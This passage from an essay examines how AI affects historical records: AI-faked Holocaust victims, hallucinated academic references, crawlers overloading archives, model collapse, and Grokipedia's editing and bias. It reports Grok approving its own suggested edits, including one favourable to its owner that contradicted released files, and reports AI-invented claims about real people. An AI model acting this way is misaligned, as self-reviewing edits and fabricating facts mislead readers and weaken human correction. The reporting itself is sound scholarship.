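Trouillot's main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and nearly upset the French army's plans. A French commander's surviving papers have more than fifty entries about a minor French general and one about Sans Souci. Published works gave his rank and first name, but later historians seldom used them. Sans Souci's rival Henry Christophe had him killed, became king and built a palace called Sans Souci. Trouillot shows that some later writers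 traced the palace's name to a Prussian palace and overlooked the dead colonel.

The four moments matter because each kind of silence needs a different remedy. Scanning the inquest file on the mill fire would help people retrieve what it contains, but it would not recover anything the workers said that the clerk never wrote down. AI-written answers and encyclopaedias, such as xAI's Grokipedia, mostly affect how people retrieve facts and judge what mattered. AI has also begun to change the sources and archives that later historians will need.

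### Invented victims of the Holocaust

Trouillot also distinguished fiction from fakes. He wrote that if he invented Soviet documents about a massacre and published the story as history, it would be a fake, because he would have broken the rules for claiming that something happened.

One Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and identified her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. No such victim existed, and the photograph was AI-generated, according to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025). The BBC traced many similar images to a network of people in Pakistan earning money from a Meta scheme that pays for popular posts. One of them, who said he didn't make Holocaust images himself, estimated that a view from a Western country was worth eight times as much as one from Asia. In a video teaching others how to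 make such posts, a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to use, and its list included the Holocaust.

Some of the fakes use real people's names. For *Holocaust for sale*, EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, checked the posts against the victim database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. Posts about Bluma Kestenberg said she was born in Kraków in 1928, but the database lists two women with that name, born elsewhere in 1889 and 1909. In Australia, spam accounts posted AI images of the survivor Eddie Jaku as a boy. His son told AAP, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, that the images look nothing like his father. A relative searching for a real victim may now find an AI-generated face attached to the victim's name.

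*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) analysed 100 fake posts from June to August 2026, mostly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. The most common stories were hopeful ones about liberation and solidarity. The platform had labelled only 34% of the posts, and 16% of the videos, as AI-generated. The sample was not random, so these figures may not hold for other camps or platforms.

The hopeful tone of the invented pictures is itself a distortion. The director of the Buchenwald memorial foundation told AFP that pictures of well-fed prisoners suggest the camps weren't so bad (CBS News, *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day*, 2026). Only a handful of genuine wartime photographs from inside Auschwitz exist, so someone who learns about the camp from Facebook could easily see more invented pictures than real ones.

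Historians can still consult the original records, but the memorials have lost some influence over how the public encounters this history, and they depend on social media companies to get it back. Meta told the BBC that the fake images did not violate its content policies. The pages the BBC had flagged broke other rules, such as those against impersonation, so Meta removed them. In January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter, Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), asking platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, label all AI-generated material and stop paying the accounts that spread distortions. Two weeks later, only TikTok had replied, according to a historian at the Hamburg memorials.

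### Real evidence that people call fake

The Auschwitz Memorial has started to receive comments claiming that its genuine photographs are AI-generated. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, someone who wants to deny an event can dismiss the evidence for it as fake without producing any evidence of their own. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case from the war in Iran. After a strike that killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren according to Iranian authorities, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. The Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and this dishonesty may have made the accusation easier to believe.

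People can also weaken good evidence by trying to improve it. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an image circulated online that was based on real footage but that AI had made clearer and more dramatic. People then used the altered image to discredit the authentic footage, according to *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026) by WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights.

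Detection software doesn't reliably settle these disputes. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* reports that one tool rated a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a coffee shop as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, while others judged it real. Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more genuine items than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of an archive's 10,000 photographs are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine photographs, so about 85% of the photographs it flagged would be genuine.

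These cases show that the liar's dividend exists, but not how common it is. Holocaust deniers rejected genuine photographs long before AI could make fake ones. The German memorials say that users increasingly doubt authentic documents, but their letter includes no measurements. An annual survey that showed people real archival photographs and asked whether they were genuine would be a good way to start measuring this doubt.

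### References to works that do not exist

Scholars' references record where their claims come from and let readers retrace the work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

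The researchers extracted the title from each reference, searched for it in two large databases, and found matches for 95.1% of the titles. They then used a language model to set aside references to non-academic material, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. After this, 1.54% remained unmatched, so they searched for those on Google Scholar.

A reference with no match in a database isn't necessarily false, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. The researchers therefore compared the share of unmatched references with the share before language models were widely used. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2022 and 14 had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 4 in every 1,000 to AI. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

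The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. Zhao and colleagues projected these trends to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total for August came from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of recent papers. Most of the affected papers contained only a few bad references among many good ones, which makes the problem harder to spot than if the bad references were concentrated in a few fraudulent papers.

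Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. That figure may somewhat overstate the journals' failure, since some unmatched references could be real but obscure works that editors were right to keep.

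*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) gives good reason to be cautious about all such audits. It rechecks its own earlier estimate and finds that everything that looked like fabrication came from errors in reading PDF files, such as lost spaces and fragments of tables. Zhao and colleagues are better protected against this, because errors that were equally common before 2023 would be part of their baseline. They also read the authors' original bibliography files for about 61% of the arXiv papers.

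According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), another large study, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 fabricated references, spread across 2,810 biomedical papers. But it verified only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may not have. Checking by hand is more reliable but covers fewer references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and some of its details are demonstrably false. The figure of 146,932 is therefore best read as a reasonable but very uncertain estimate, though both large studies found that the problem was growing.

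Invented references can also become harder to detect over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of several papers. Their method accepts a title as real if enough papers cite it, so a widely copied invention would pass. When invented references named real researchers, they tended to name prominent ones, with 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. Like the French commander's papers, these references add mentions of people who were already mentioned often.

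### Archives that crawlers knock offline

The New School, a university in New York, has put many of its archival collections online. In recent months, programs called crawlers, which copy web pages to train AI models, have sent the site so many requests that it often slows down or fails. *Can Archives Remain Open in the Age of AI?* (Martinez, 2026) describes a student who wanted to see the architect Joseph Urban's drawings of a university building. The archive had digitised many of them in 2016, but the page kept crashing, so she booked a visit to the reading room.

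She could visit because she lived nearby. A scholar in Lagos who needs the same drawings may have to do without them. Digitisation had given distant readers access to these records that they never had before, and the crawlers are now reducing that access.

Website operators can ask crawlers to stay out with a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary, and Martinez reports that AI crawlers now ignore it. The problem seems to be common. The GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums and libraries, surveyed 43 institutions for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), and 39 said their traffic had recently increased. However, affected institutions were probably more likely to respond, and website operators can't always tell whose crawler is visiting.

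To keep out AI companies' crawlers, an archive can require people to log in, limit how many pages they open or block whole networks, but each of these measures also keeps out some human readers. Archives could offer AI companies a single file to download, which would be cheaper for everyone than copying the site page by page, but only if the companies used it.

Some news publishers have also restricted access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. Readers can use these copies to see what an article said before someone changed or deleted it. Nieman Lab's *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawler and that *The Guardian* had limited the Archive's access. Both publishers worried that AI companies would take their articles from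 the saved copies.

Their concern is understandable, but acting on it may hurt historians. If no outside library saves a newspaper's website, the publisher has the only full record of what it published and can change it without anyone noticing. The public's loss here doesn't quite fit the working definition of epistemic dispossession, because control passes to the publisher rather than to an AI company. AI companies can therefore cause the public to lose control over knowledge without gaining that control themselves.

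### How models can lose rare cases

AI-generated text also ends up on the web, where developers may collect it to train the next model. If they trained each model only on the output of the one before, rare facts would gradually disappear. Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, quotes Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who named this model collapse and described it as a process in which "models start forgetting improbable events over time". It happens in a few steps:

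1. A model learns from human writing in which a certain fact appears once in every 1,000 sentences.
2. The model generates 1,000 new sentences. Even if it has learned the right frequency, there is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times).
3. Developers train a second model on those sentences alone. If the fact is missing, the second model can't learn it.
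4. Each later generation can lose more facts, and has no way of recovering those already lost.

Common facts are much less likely to be lost, since a sample of 1,000 sentences will almost certainly include a fact that appears in one sentence out of ten. The process would therefore be most likely to lose facts about small towns, minor languages and people like Colonel Sans Souci.

Keeping the original data largely prevents this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with each new model's output and adding that output to the existing data. Errors kept growing when they replaced the data but stayed below a limit when they added to it. They proved this for a simple statistical model and also observed it in experiments with language and image models. In the example above, the fact would still be in the original sentences, so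 every later model would have a chance to learn it.

A general model collapse looks unlikely, because developers have good reason to keep their old data and models have improved a lot even as the web has filled with AI-generated text. But old data can't cover new events. If a local newspaper closes and nobody else writes about the town, there will be no original record of what happens there next year. Shumailov and colleagues expect data from genuine human interactions to become more valuable. That gives AI companies a reason to help archives stay open, but also to send more crawlers.

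### Records that people can now read

Archives hold far more handwriting than historians have time to read. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries and colleagues (2024) tested language models on English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got about 6% to 7% of the characters wrong, and the error rate fell to as low as 1.8% when a model corrected a first transcription. The models did better than specialised software at around a fiftieth of the cost, and today's models are much stronger.

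Such transcripts need checking, because a language model tends to produce likely words. It may replace the unusual surname a family historian is looking for with a common one. Keeping the scan beside the transcript lets readers catch such errors. If the woman who is curious about the mill fire can't read the coroner's handwriting, she could photograph the inquest file, search the transcript for "door" and then check the original page.

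People have also used general-purpose AI models to solve historical ciphers. A solution to a long cipher is easier to trust than a transcript of bad handwriting, because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn the whole message into sensible text.

These tools help people who never trained as palaeographers or codebreakers with silences at the point of retrieval, when a document has survived but hardly anyone can read it. They help less with earlier silences, because even a perfect transcript of the French commander's papers would still contain only one entry about Sans Souci.

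### A voice for the past

In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video in which a likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, addressed the man who shot him. The likeness said, in words written by Pelkey's sister, that it was an AI recreation and that it believed in forgiveness. According to The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, the judge said he loved the video and felt that it was genuine.

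The video disclosed how it was made, so it was not a fake in Trouillot's sense. But the essay argues that the ethical boundaries would have been much clearer if the sister had testified in her own name about what she thought her brother would have wanted. That seems right, because the court could then have asked her how she knew, but it could not question her dead brother about lines he never spoke.

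Scholars of memory disagree about what is happening in such cases. Hoskins argues that AI produces "a past that never existed", because it generates memories that nobody had. Hannelore Kaufmann fits this description, since no such girl existed. Hoskins adds that people can now converse with this past, for example through chatbots that imitate the dead.

In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) sees AI as the past itself acting in the present. He rejects Vallor's image of AI as a mirror that reflects past data, and compares a model to a dish because it is made of that data as a dish is made of its ingredients. On this view, even using a program to find a tumour on a scan is an act of memory, and the main danger is that the past gains too much power over the living, for instance if courts rely on machines built from earlier data. Öhman accepts that a model's output may give an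 inaccurate or incomplete picture of the past.

The two accounts are compatible because Hoskins mostly describes what comes out of a model, and Öhman mostly describes what goes in. A model learns from traces that people left, archives kept and somebody digitised. It therefore has far more material from people whom others already wrote about, so it is misleading to say that the past as a whole gains a voice. Living people at AI companies then choose the data and shape the answers, so the power that Öhman attributes to the past belongs largely to them.

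Many people already ask chatbots about history. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 18.6% of respondents in the US and 12.7% in Germany had used them to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh warns that chatbots can give distorted answers even to ordinary questions, but he sees promise in avatars of survivors and in chatbots that draw on high-quality information. An avatar is easiest to defend if the survivor agreed to it and recorded the answers, because the words are then the survivor's own testimony.

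### Showing where a record came from

Provenance is the documented origin and handling of a record, and engineers have developed two main ways to attach it to digital files. One is a signed history, which a camera or editing program can attach under the C2PA standard, supported by many technology and media companies. It describes how the file was made and changed, and its digital signature exposes later tampering. The other is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company's software adds to an image, video or sound.

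Watermarks can work well when the company that made the AI tool cooperates. In October 2026, a video appeared to show a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete road barrier. OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark indicating that the video came from OpenAI's software, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). But a missing watermark proves little, because a forger can use a model that doesn't add one. Signed histories are also easily lost, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't include them.

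Neither method can authenticate a photograph from 1944. A signed scan shows that an archive scanned a print, but not that the print is genuine. To establish that, archivists rely on older methods, such as finding the negative, recording who donated the print and comparing it with other documents. EDMO exposed Bluma Kestenberg's invented biography by looking her up in a database that Yad Vashem had built from such work. The check is simple, but it works only if people maintain the database and keep it open.

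Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reports that Google and Germany's culture minister are funding protection against AI falsifications of history. Memorials could also make their pictures easier to check by publishing the photographer, date, donor and archive number with each one they post. A fake could copy this format, but a reader could look up the archive number.

But stricter rules about provenance could create new silences in the historical record. Trouillot pointed out that archives set rules for credibility that rank some witnesses and evidence above others and exclude some altogether. If courts and newspapers believed only footage with a signed history, they would ignore footage from a bystander whose old phone can't sign it, or from a protester who removed the provenance data to avoid arrest. A signature should count in a record's favour, but the lack of one shouldn't be enough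 to reject it.

Good provenance does not always require new technology. When the woman writes down what her grandmother said about the locked door, she can add who told her grandmother, when she heard the story and which parts she is unsure of. The county archive could keep her note with the inquest file, and later readers could use these details to judge how much weight to give it.

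## Reference works written by AI, and who controls them

The woman's note about the locked door may sit in the county archive for years before anyone asks for it. Most people who look up the mill fire will read a summary that someone else wrote, so it matters who can write and correct that summary. On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its language model, Grok.

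Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and said the goal of his alternative, Grokipedia, was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Tuquero (2025) reports that the day after the launch, Musk predicted Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

### Two ways to correct an error

Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year. When one of them changes an article, the site keeps the earlier version, and anyone who disagrees can undo the change or argue about it on a public talk page. These arguments are mostly about sources. McGrady (2025) explains in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* that Wikipedia defines neutrality as a proportional summary of what the best available sources say. Editors can't add their own research, and they prefer secondary sources, such as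 a historian's book, to the documents the historian used.

These rules keep out a lot of nonsense, but also some good evidence. If the woman added her grandmother's story to an article about the mill, another editor could rightly remove it. The story would be more likely to stay if the local history society published an article about the inquest first.

Grok made many of Grokipedia's articles by revising Wikipedia's, which Wikipedia's licence allows. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk as saying that programmers had instructed Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, adding, changing and deleting material. Readers can't edit the articles themselves, but they can highlight a passage, propose a change and cite a source, and Grok then approves or rejects the change. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), an experienced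 Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions described the task as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. A writer in Prospect had to use this process to request a correction after Grok invented a subtitle for their first book.

In the site's first few months, Grok decided on half of all suggested edits within about three minutes, whereas a dispute on Wikipedia can go on for a very long time. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own. By then, more than three-quarters of the suggestions came from Grok. One of them would have added to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. Grok suggested this a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times. When a model reviews its own suggestions, whatever misled it the first time may mislead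 it again.

### What Grok rewrote

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares Grokipedia in the week it launched with English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, or 99.8% of the site, and matched them by title to Wikipedia articles. They split both versions into overlapping passages and used a Google model to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing the lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical passages.

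56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these averaged 0.90 in similarity to Wikipedia. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of them were also copies. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, yet it reproduced Wikipedia's typo "Commissioned on 1996". This is a small case of what Davis calls epistemic detachment, since the sentences written by Wikipedia's volunteers now circulate without any link to their authors.

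Grok had mostly left short, weak articles alone and rewritten the ones that rank highest on Wikipedia's quality scale. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, it had rewritten biographies, politics, society and history more than science and technology. Articles on subjects Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. This pattern fits Musk's complaints about Wikipedia. The scores can't show whether a rewrite made an article better or worse, and they can miss a one-word change that alters what a sentence implies.

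The two encyclopaedias also differ in what they cite:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to websites with high scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

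Three of these rows measure Grokipedia by the standards of Wikipedia, the encyclopaedia it was meant to replace, and Grokipedia's supporters could fairly call that unjust. The last row doesn't use those standards, and it also favours Wikipedia. But most citations on each site have no rating. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

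Some of Grokipedia's citations are harder to defend by any standard. It cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A claim from Grok's reply then appeared near the top of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation as its source. Anyone on X could therefore prompt Grok to write something that Grok might later cite in Grokipedia.

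Later studies mostly agree about the copying and the changes in tone. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) finds that Grok largely kept the structure of Wikipedia's accounts, including who did what to whom, but used more moralised language and emphasised conflict more. Mohammadi and Yasseri studied Wikipedia's most-edited pages and found that about 66% of the Grokipedia versions differed markedly. The rewritten articles were longer and harder to read. On average, Grokipedia gave 20 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable and cite fewer sources*.

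### Five months without corrections

Grokipedia had over six million articles by August 2026, up from about 885,000 at launch, but people could no longer get them corrected. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. It also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found that none of the articles had changed.

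Nearly all the suggestions were factual corrections, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those, so the freeze wasn't a response to spam. One suggestion left pending was to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June.

The site's record of past decisions had also become unreliable. In mid-March, xAI's software seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopaedia at once. The log then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected, because each suggestion was tied to a highlighted passage and many of those passages no longer existed. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved changes from its first week, and nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

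Silverman (2026) reports in *Briefing* that Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September. Mantzarlis then checked its pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April, and eight named the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom, for example, still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia had made that change on the day Burnham took over.

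Few people visit Grokipedia directly. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while Wikipedia gets hundreds of millions of page views a day. But chatbots also cite Grokipedia in their answers, so people who would never choose to read Musk's encyclopaedia may be getting some of their facts from it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. The count doesn't show what the questions were about, so it's unclear how many of the citations were for harmless facts, such as the length of a river.

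### Which way the articles lean

The evidence partly supports Musk's critics, who expected Grokipedia to favour his politics. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For every sentence, a classifier estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. In the February 2026 sample, the Grokipedia biography seemed to come from a more conservative author than the Wikipedia one for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, the latter close to an even split.

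Koch and Posztos found that the more conservatively a politician had voted in Congress, the more conservative their biography's author seemed. This relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further to the left on Grokipedia, whereas a simple bias towards Republicans would have moved everyone to the right. Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

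They also looked for signs that Musk's interests affected the biographies. His political group had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies moved right by about as much as those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. With so few politicians, the comparison could miss modest favouritism, but it makes strong favouritism unlikely.

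The classifier can't tell an author who supports a politician from one who describes the politician's views in detail. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) instead examines whether articles are biased for or against their subjects. Four language models (Grok, Anthropic's Claude, and models from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek) rated the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on each of 1,394 members of government from around the world.

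All four models rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Overall, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians on the economic right and more critical of social liberals, while Wikipedia's favoured social liberals. Vlahos and colleagues gave the models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's, but the ratings changed little in a test without it.

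Wikipedia also has a measurable slant, as Musk's supporters had complained. Its articles are less biased on this measure, but there is some evidence that they are too favorable to social liberals.

### Old biases and new ones

Yasseri conceded much of this before Grokipedia existed. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, points out that 80% to 90% of English Wikipedia's editors identify as male, and that men also wrote most of the older sources they cite. Because editors may only summarise what others have published, Wikipedia inherits the biases of newspapers and universities. He replied to Musk that Grok would inherit these biases too, because it learned from the same material, including Wikipedia. He also warned that a model's smooth prose can hide disagreement, which Wikipedia's talk pages make visible.

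His prediction was partly right. In his later study with Mohammadi, both encyclopaedias still cited mostly left-leaning news sources, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. But Grokipedia's sources had shifted right on subjects such as religion and history, so it had added its own bias to those it copied.

An alternative can still expose gaps in Wikipedia, as Bill Adair's case shows. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in his 700-word Wikipedia article, but it dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. His Grokipedia article has 5,600 words and at least 32 errors. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He nevertheless thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find details in obscure parts of the web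 and to add balance to articles that need it.

When McGrady asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks sources, it produced a table that, for many subjects, ranked official records and posts by verified X users as high as academic papers or higher. For historical events, its examples of good primary documents included the Kremlin's website. McGrady acknowledges that a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but he thinks that opening an encyclopaedia to primary sources may be Grokipedia's most instructive experiment. Grokipedia might accept a scan of the inquest file that Wikipedia's editors would hesitate to use, but someone would then have to judge its value as evidence. In his early review, *Grokipedia*, Sanger traced several errors to bad sources and found that Grok could not tell that they were unreliable. His finding is more telling because he is a long-standing critic of Wikipedia.

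McGrady's main objection to Grokipedia is that Musk decides what counts as neutral. He argues that since Pliny the Elder in the first century, people who compiled encyclopaedias have needed the support of an emperor, a bishop or an investor. Wikipedia was unusual because it had no owner whose approval its writers needed. He sees Grokipedia as using new technology to bring back the old hierarchy.

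The philosopher Carolina Flores is less worried about Grokipedia's influence on the general public. *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, but it Might Divide Us More* (Flores, 2025) cites research suggesting that fake news sites make up only about 0.1% of the average American's media diet. Flores expects that people who dislike Musk will distrust Grokipedia, and that those who rely on it will mostly agree with it already. Flores compares it to Conservapedia, a conservative alternative that failed to displace Wikipedia after 2006. Flores worries that a politically powerful minority will find new justifications for its views and have fewer facts in common with everyone else.

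The traffic figures support Flores's argument about people who visit Grokipedia directly, and the finding that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum is consistent with the worry about division. The argument is weaker for chatbot users. Conservapedia's readers had to visit the site, and could decide whether to trust it before reading it. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question hasn't made that decision about Grokipedia, and probably won't open the link that would prompt them to.

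### Control inside the model

A company that owns a model can change what the model writes without rewriting any articles. It chooses the training data and can train the model further on answers it prefers. Research cited by Koch and Posztos shows that this further training can shift a model's political leaning. The company can also add hidden instructions to every request, for example to distrust a certain newspaper. It can filter the output or limit which sources the model searches.

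Musk has used this kind of control. McGrady and CJR cite an analysis by *The New York Times*, which found that he had been involved in altering Grok's responses and that the changes had moved them to the right on several issues. But this control is imprecise. Yasseri cites a study in which Grok's answers to 2,500 political questions were closer to the centre than those of three rival models but still leaned left. Musk built Grokipedia to replace Wikipedia, but Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, rated it as the less neutral of the two.

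Newspaper owners have always been able to pressure editors, and encyclopaedias have had owners for most of their history. But an owner who wants to slant ten thousand articles normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or talk to a reporter. With a model, a small team can change one instruction and regenerate every article. The March rewrite shows how quickly xAI could do this, though there is no evidence that the rewrite had a political purpose.

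Governments can use the same methods. Rules that China issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese company has to consider the state's view of history when it trains a model. Russia has Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned alternative copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia. Ruwiki runs on Wikipedia's software, which records individual edits. This made it easier to inspect than the privately owned Grokipedia, which uses different software that didn't let Triedman and Mantzarlis follow changes in this way.

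Models from different countries also disagree about what counts as bias. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. National origin doesn't explain this gap, since Grok and Mistral were closer to DeepSeek than to Claude. The articles were about politicians, so the ratings can't show how Chinese and American models would differ in describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Finding out would require asking the models about the same contested events, in several languages, and having historians compare the answers.

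None of these studies measured whether a slanted article changes a reader's mind. The nearest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that people who got no feedback often believed an adviser that was always wrong. Participants in that study could in principle have worked out the right answers. A reader who wants to know whether a dead politician was honest gets no feedback either and has much less chance of working it out, but may hold stronger opinions to begin with. The effect on political views may not be as large.

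### Who lost what

Grokipedia meets only some of the four conditions for epistemic dispossession. The power in question is the ability to write and correct a widely used reference work. Wikipedia's volunteers still have that power, as in principle does anyone who joins them, and Wikipedia has far more readers and citations from AI systems than Grokipedia. xAI gained control of a copy, which Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to make. Volunteers can reasonably complain when the copy leaves out their credit, but they can still edit Wikipedia.

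The people Grokipedia describes have a stronger complaint. Its first entry on DiResta, which she never agreed to, said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta says this is a fabrication. On Wikipedia, she couldn't have edited her own biography, but she could have explained the error on its talk page, where any of thousands of editors might have fixed it. On Grokipedia, a subject's only recourse within the site is to ask Grok for a correction, and from late April to late September 2026 that didn't work. During those months, a chatbot might have repeated a false claim to an employer.

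Even this is only a partial loss, because the subject can still publish a reply elsewhere, as DiResta did. The loss would become much more serious if AI systems started using Grokipedia over other sources, or if Wikipedia lost so many readers that too few remained to maintain it. Contributors to Grokipedia have already experienced some of this loss. 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in total. When the reviews stopped, one of them wrote that an xAI employee had acknowledged the complaint but couldn't say when reviews would resume. If the same thing happened at Wikipedia, its editors could copy the whole encyclopaedia, including its history, and continue somewhere else.

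## One model, many communities

Musk wanted to replace an encyclopaedia he disliked. But a widely used model could also displace a community's way of understanding the world without anyone intending it, because most of the text the model learned from came from outside that community.

### A default that nobody chose

Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that generative AI turns the majority's way of knowing into a default and treats every other way as a deviation. Their argument has roughly five steps:

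1. Developers train most models on text from the internet, where English and Western writing dominates.
2. Training makes the common assumptions in this text the model's default, and nobody can pick out which of its internal numbers are responsible.
3. Developers then adjust the model to make it safe and fair, which changes its answers but not the knowledge underneath.
4. As people come to rely on such models for information and culture, they measure other ways of knowing against a default that the communities concerned had no part in setting.
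5. Laws that protect minorities look for a biased decision, pressure from outside or a silenced speaker, and here there may be none.

Abiri and Towfigh conclude that lawmakers should regulate how companies build models, including the training data, and not just what the finished products do. A court can strike down an employer's demand for a diploma that has nothing to do with the job, but a chatbot has no single requirement that a court could remove. A minority school can choose the books in its library, but if it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it also adopts whatever assumptions the model learned. A rule against insulting answers does not help a community whose ideas the model never mentions.

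The first two steps have some support. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, cites a study that asked which two of three words, such as bread, lettuce and oven, belong together. People in Western countries tend to pair bread with lettuce, because both are foods, while people in many other countries pair bread with the oven that bakes it. ChatGPT's answers resembled the Western ones.

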